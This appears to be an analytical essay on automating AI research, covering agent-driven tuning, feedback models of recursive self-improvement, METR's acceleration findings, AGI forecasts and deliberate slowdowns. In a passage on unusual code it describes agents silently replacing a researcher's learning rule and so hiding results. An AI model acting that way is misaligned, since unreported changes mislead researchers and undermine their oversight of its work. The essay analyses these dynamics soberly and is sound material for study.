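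Automation could also give people more time to explore new methods. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a hypothetical researcher with a good insight who has agents try countless variations on it instead of spending months recruiting colleagues. The essay also predicts that people will keep arguing over which research directions get compute, so a researcher with free time could still be short of it.

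There is little public evidence on what researchers do with the time they save. Kwa's examples from METR were mostly extra work on existing projects, such as repeating a whole statistical analysis as a check. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and presumably spend some of the saved time supervising them. Neither example shows people moving to riskier questions. A laboratory could find out whether its researchers do this by labelling each experiment as refining its current approach or testing a different one, then comparing each type's share of staff time and compute before and after it adopted agents.

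Agents could also search for new methods themselves. Karpathy's tuning loop found its 20 improvements in about 700 experiments, a success rate of roughly 1 in 35 (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use swarms of agents to tune small models and apply the best ideas to larger ones. Critics replied that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older techniques that search automatically for better network designs and settings. Those systems tend to make changes at random or by imitating evolution. Karpathy answered that a language model makes the search much more powerful because it can read papers, learn from earlier experiments and write any code.

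A search of this kind could aim directly at adaptability. Agents could invent learning rules for tiny networks and score each rule by how few examples a network needs to master a new task. This would make part of the search for fluid intelligence a well-specified task, but researchers would need to guard against overfitting to the score. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that some gains from one of Karpathy's sessions did not appear in the next, and that running hundreds of experiments against the same test data may produce changes that work only on those data.

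### Code unlike anything in the training data

Searching for new methods involves writing a lot of unusual code, which agents were bad at in 2025. Karpathy ran into this with nanochat, his new program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot. When a model trains on eight chips, each chip works out its own adjustments from part of the data, and the program has to combine them. Most people use a standard tool for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard tool.

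He told Patel that agents were "not net useful" for the project, and that models were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before. They did help him rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, because he had a working version to compare against and tests to catch mistakes. He gave the models' weakness at writing new code as one reason he expected slower progress than many of his colleagues did.

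An agent's mistakes can hide good ideas as well as waste time. If an agent replaces an unusual learning rule with the normal one without telling the researcher, the experiment will show no difference, and she may conclude that her idea has no effect. An agent that makes this mistake in half of all prototypes would hide half of the good ideas, and more trials of the same ideas might not reveal them.

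Karpathy changed his mind quickly. Two months later, according to Robert Wiblin, he was calling agents "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. By March 2026 he had an agent improving a cut-down version of nanochat, the program that agents had kept misunderstanding. This was easier than writing the program, because the agent had only 630 lines to work on and a score that showed when a change had helped, and nanochat had been public for five months.

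Other evidence from 2026 also shows that agents can help with unusual code. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents did all the engineering for two research questions whose answers were not public, and Astra wrote new tools for games it had never seen. So Karpathy's original verdict that agents don't help with such code is out of date.

The pattern behind it persists. In a later talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that models do very well on the kinds of problem their reinforcement learning covered and struggle outside them. Claude Opus 4.7 could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines, yet it advised him to walk to a car wash. OpenAI's agents still did worst at the kinds of work where they had probably seen the fewest examples. Agents will probably speed up research on unusual designs, but by less than they speed up refinements of the transformer.

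To measure the difference, researchers could specify twenty small training programs for agents to write, ten conventional and ten that break a common convention, such as training a network without the usual method of calculating adjustments. Hidden tests would check whether each program met its specification. If agents failed more often on the unusual ten, researchers could count how often they had gone back to the convention, which would show whether Karpathy's problem was still the cause.

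### Questions without a quick score

An automated loop needs results within minutes or hours, so it favours questions that can be answered that quickly. AI research already tends to favour such questions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field uses the same metrics to judge progress and to drive it, which lets performance improve faster than understanding. If agents make measurable questions far easier to answer, a researcher with a vague but important question may find it harder to justify working on it.

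A quick test can also reject the better method. Suppose one change makes training 2.5 times as efficient at every scale. Another change gives a gain of

*f*(*C*) = 1.5 × (*C*/*C*₀)^0.2,

where *C*₀ is the compute of the small test. A loop that keeps whichever change scores higher in the small test would choose the constant gain of 2.5 over the gain of 1.5. With 1,000 times as much compute, the rejected change would give a gain of about 6, and with a million times as much, about 24. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable methods might even make small models worse.

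Their own experiments suggest a remedy: test each idea at several model sizes. They detected the transformer's growing advantage this way, using models of fewer than 30 million parameters. An automated search could do the same and rank ideas by how fast the gain grows with model size, as well as by how large it is in the smallest test. This would use several times as much compute per idea, but far less than a full-scale run.

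Gundlach and colleagues, however, knew in hindsight which two designs to compare, and other researchers had already spent years learning how to train transformers well. Researchers don't yet have that knowledge about a new design, so it can look bad only because its settings are wrong. For example, researchers long believed that a simple training method called SGD was much worse for transformers than another method, Adam, until work with carefully chosen settings found only a very small gap. Automated tuning could make such comparisons fairer. If agents spent 100 trials tuning each unusual design before anyone judged it, some neglected ideas might look much better.

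Tuning doesn't help when researchers can't say what would count as success. Someone still has to turn "learns on the job as a person does" into a test that a system can't pass with a narrow trick.

### Money, chips and the pull of current methods

Commercial success has redirected AI research before. DeepMind's early work centred on reinforcement learning, but after OpenAI turned transformers into ChatGPT, Google's researchers rushed to catch up on language models, according to the newsletter Transformer. Automation could draw even more research towards profitable products by making each further improvement to them cheaper.

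Hardware favours the same methods because chips and their software have developed alongside transformers. A promising design that runs ten times slower on these chips needs a tenfold advantage to make up for it. Agents could reduce this handicap, because writing fast kernels is one of the things they do best. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* notes that new tools for generating kernels make it easier to produce optimisations that let a new architecture scale up.

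Investors have also begun to fund alternatives outside the largest companies. The table gives the amounts that the newsletter reports.

| Laboratory | Main approach | Recent funding |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, founded by LeCun | World models that predict abstract descriptions | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence, founded by Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | over $1 billion |
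| World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs, co-founded by Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

At $3 an hour per chip, $1 billion would rent about 38,000 chips for a year. That is ample for testing prototypes, since the original transformer was trained on eight chips in a few days, but it may not be enough to compete at the largest scale. The biggest companies are hedging too. OpenAI, for example, recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

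So far these laboratories have shown little that current methods cannot do. Unreasonable Labs reported that its system had designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing. When the newsletter's author and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades. Odyssey's chief executive compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. These models also need first-person video of ordinary tasks. Some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry, and coding agents can't do much to speed up that filming.

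The new laboratories can still rent the same agents as everyone else. If one of them found a better way to learn after its agents had built and tuned hundreds of prototypes, automation would have helped, even though the idea came from a person. If the breakthrough came mainly from years of new video, automation would have helped much less. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, raises the possibility that language models could themselves invent a way to keep learning. He doubts this will happen soon, because he expects that working outside the methods that produced them will be too hard for the models.

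## Whether the gains compound, and how much sooner agents would arrive

Adaptable general agents might come from refining current methods or from an idea nobody has had yet. Either way, when they arrive depends on how the pace of research changes after automation first speeds it up. Better AI systems can speed up work on their successors, which can speed it up again. But research also gets harder as people and agents use up the easier improvements. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same, can therefore speed up, continue at a steady pace or slow down.

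### The loop after full automation

The simplest case is a laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this case in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, and later work often uses the same kind of model. The loop has three steps:

1. AI researchers improve the laboratory's software until the same chips can do twice as much research.
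2. The laboratory now has the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers.
3. They work on the next doubling, which takes more effort than the last because the easier improvements are gone.

The outcome depends on the *returns to research effort*, written *r*, which is how many times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each new doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. If twice as many researchers get through twice as much work, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

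2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people who published in each of three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% range includes values below 1. The widest range is 0.38 to 2.71.

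To estimate how long this would take, Chan and colleagues average the three estimates and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The 17 months start at full automation, and the estimate holds only if *r* stays at this level and nothing else limits research.

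The timing also depends on how much extra researchers speed up progress, which can't be worked out from *r* alone. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That seems optimistic, since Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. With the same *r* of about 1.4, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months if doubling the workforce only doubled the speed, and about 44 months if it raised the speed by 41%.

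The number of automated researchers probably wouldn't limit progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson suggests that the number of top human researchers driving the biggest advances may be only in the "double digits".

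Even 20 million researchers would have to share the chips for experiments and wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring about two and a half years' worth of progress, so many discoveries would have to wait for the next run. Laboratories could keep improving a model after its main training, or use efficiency gains to shorten runs, but nobody knows how much either would help.

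The historical estimates may also be too high for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Software and computing power improved together in the past, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on extra compute, as was the case for much of the gain from the transformer. But the estimates may be too low in other ways. Most leave out improvements made after pre-training. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, although no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one.

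*r* can't stay above 1 forever, because the model would then predict infinite progress in a finite time. That is impossible, since hardware can run only so fast and researchers must solve some problems in sequence. A value above 1 therefore predicts that progress will accelerate, but not for how long.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

No laboratory has reached full automation. Even in the 26% of Anthropic's research work that Claude led in August, people supervised. Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. In the September version of their paper, they multiply three quantities:

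- how much software efficiency grows, in percentage terms, when research effort grows by 1%;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the third with Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

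They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. When Anthropic launched its coding agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Even if the fourfold gain is real, 9% is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They think the staff very probably overestimated the gain. Using Kwa's uplift of 2.5 instead would give about 6% per point.

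The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because estimates of how fast software improves differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes if research inputs still triple each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Source of the estimate | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 6.3 times | Implied by Chan and colleagues' doubling time | 9% |
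| 10 times | Epoch AI | 7% |

A true fourfold gain would sustain the loop, or very nearly sustain it, at the two higher rates, but a 2.5-fold gain would fall short at all three. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and at OpenAI the share of research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose AI's uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last six would be about 18% per point, which is above even the strictest threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. A laboratory could check this by measuring how much each new model adds to research, instead of comparing its latest model with no AI.

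Both September papers predate METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding makes a strong loop more plausible, but doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. METR's central estimate implies that AI makes methods improve about 2.1 times as fast, under the assumptions used earlier to separate compute from methods. Spread over at least 16 points, that speedup is less than 5% per point.

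### What exactly would compound

A self-sustaining loop could still fail to speed up progress in adaptability. The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Progress in these could accelerate while broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy, lag behind for lack of suitable data. Crystallized skill at AI research would then compound while fluid intelligence improved at roughly its old rate.

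Automating routine research could bring adaptable general agents sooner if a narrow system, while optimising benchmark scores, discovered a way of learning from few examples that also updated the model during use. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility but don't estimate how likely it is. It would be the clearest case of the launchpad claim, because routine optimisation would have led to the missing method.

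An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half of a laboratory's training compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. An acceleration would also end once engineering gains reached their limits, such as a chip's full capacity.

In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models more capable. This loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, but it could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone could not.

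### Feedback that fades can still save years

Progress doesn't have to become self-sustaining for AI assistance to bring a milestone forward. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a* / σ.

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the potential gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, integration and training. If *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, but if it is below 1, the effect shrinks with each generation.

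*R* equals *r* when research is fully automated and none of the potential gain is lost, but *R* also applies to laboratories where people still do much of the work. Suppose *r* would be 1.4 under full automation. If slow reviews and failed runs reduce the gain to 60% of its potential, *R* is 0.84 and improvements fade. *R* passes 1 when the laboratory realizes about 71% of the potential gain. A laboratory could therefore cross this threshold by getting better at checking and adopting its agents' work, without a more capable model.

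Burtsev then calculates how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and superintelligence, meaning much higher performance on those tasks. His five scenarios differ only in how strong the feedback is.

| Feedback from AI to AI research | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Weak, with *R* always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
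| Moderate, with *R* slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even the weak feedback brings AGI forward by more than two and a half years. In the moderate scenario, *R* falls back below 1 well before AGI arrives, but the laboratory keeps the lead it has gained. Feedback saves far more time on the way to superintelligence because it has longer to act and because Burtsev assumes that research becomes much harder near the limits of a given approach.

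These dates are only illustrations, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different patterns and nobody has measured them. He took the 24 years without feedback from a survey in which the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. Those experts may already have expected AI to speed up research, in which case the other scenarios count some of that effect twice.

Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each shares improvements that add 0.4 to the other's *R*. Their combined *R* is 1.1, so together they could sustain the process even though neither could alone. Studying one laboratory at a time could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

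The delay between generations limits how fast gains can compound. If *R* is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to lead to a better research system, a small early gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers and chips the laboratory adds. A laboratory could pass the threshold well before anyone noticed. A laboratory still below the threshold could also progress very quickly by spending more.

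### From speed to dates

Even if the pace of research doubled, agents could arrive at very different dates, depending on how much work remains before fluid general agents are possible. Nobody knows how much that is, so the next table gives illustrations, not forecasts. It shows how long it would take to finish work that would need 6 or 20 years at the old pace.

| Pace of progress | 6 years of work | 20 years of work |
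|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 years | 20 years |
| Twice as fast throughout | 3 years | 10 years |
| Twice as fast for half the work, unchanged for the rest | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| Twice as fast at first, with the extra speed halving every year | 4.6 years | 18.6 years |
| Twice as fast at first, then doubling every year | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |

In the last case, the pace after *t* years is 2 × 2^*t* times the old one. The work done by year *T*, counted in years at the old pace, is

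2(2^*T* − 1) / ln 2,

which reaches 6 when *T* is about 1.6. If the pace really did keep doubling, another 14 years of work would add only about 1.4 years to the wait. Disagreements about how far off these agents are would then matter much less than disagreements about whether the gains compound. In the other rows, the amount of remaining work matters a great deal.

Automation can't make the wait for adaptable general agents shorter than the time taken by the steps it doesn't speed up. If three of the six years are spent collecting video of ordinary tasks or waiting for someone to have the right idea, the wait is at least three years, even if everything else takes no time.

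Comparing progress with the old pace also overstates how much time AI saves. METR's best guess about what caused the acceleration implies that Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. Work that would have taken six years at the old pace would then take five years without AI and three with it, so AI would save two years, not three.

The doubled pace also applies only to well-specified tasks. If adaptability is improving only 1.2 times as fast as before, progress that would have taken six years would still take five, no matter how quickly benchmark scores rise.

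### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly concern other milestones than fluid general agents. Some of these milestones need less adaptability, and others are much more demanding.

Some forecasts and targets concern AI research itself. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's target is a model that can do AI research by March 2028. Chan and colleagues note that if METR's recent trend in time horizons continues, AI systems would complete research projects of several months by mid-2028, though longer tasks are not necessarily less familiar.

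The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads. Thezvi quotes him as expecting Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the curve used. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% in early 2027. In either case, people would still supervise the work.

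The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Among the 205 AI experts it surveyed in spring 2026, the median date was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2039 to 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. An agent could adapt well to new situations long before it met this standard, so fluid general agents may arrive before the median date even if the experts are right about AGI.

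The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a much faster course. In the scenario's early 2027, AI research reaches roughly the speed-up that METR measured, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. Rodriguez points out that METR's finding, if correct, puts the real world a few months ahead of the scenario. But *AI 2027* is one detailed story, and getting an early step roughly right doesn't confirm the later ones.

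Before METR's report, even many people who took rapid progress seriously expected less acceleration. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8%.

In Redwood Research's post on Mythos, Greenblatt had already put his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, about four years away. He said he would shorten that to about 1.3 years if he came to believe that AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast. METR's central estimate implies that AI is about that useful, at least if compute and better methods contributed equally to progress in the past.

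After reading METR's report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely than he did before. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. These revisions deserve some weight because both men have studied the subject closely, and Greenblatt moved against his own earlier forecast. But they aren't independent confirmations, because both men were responding to the public version of the same report, where they couldn't see its most informative evidence. The experts' median of 2050 also predates the report, and a new survey might give an earlier date.

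### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these forecasts depend partly on whether laboratories work as fast as they can, which they did not always do in 2026. OpenAI shut down its training service in late July, announced in August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and paused training of its most capable models in September after another incident.

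On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. ETV Bharat notes that METR was in the middle of its assessment at the time. METR still found a doubled pace in October, so Anthropic had not yet returned to its old pace despite the support for a slowdown.

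If the gains from automation would otherwise compound, limiting the pace of research can delay agents more than a temporary halt. Suppose the pace starts at double the old one and then doubles every year. Work that would have taken six years at the old pace then takes 1.6 years. A six-month halt would extend that to 2.1 years, while holding the pace at double the old one would extend it to 3 years. But a limit is harder to enforce than a halt, because laboratories would have to agree on a measure of progress and outsiders would need to see models that the companies have not released.

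Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare for this by developing ways to verify such agreements, pause particular research workloads in data centres, and limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They acknowledge that delay also postpones AI's benefits, and that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

Some delays come from people outside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Fewer data centres would slow both the economic loop and the experiments that agents propose.

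In Burtsev's model, cutting research effort slows progress without changing whether the gains compound, so progress could accelerate again once the effort returned. Reducing the share of AI's improvements that reaches the next system would lower *R* itself. Requiring people to understand and approve every AI-written change before it goes into the next system might do this. But a company would lose much of the speed it gained by automating its research, so it probably wouldn't follow such a rule for long unless its rivals did too.
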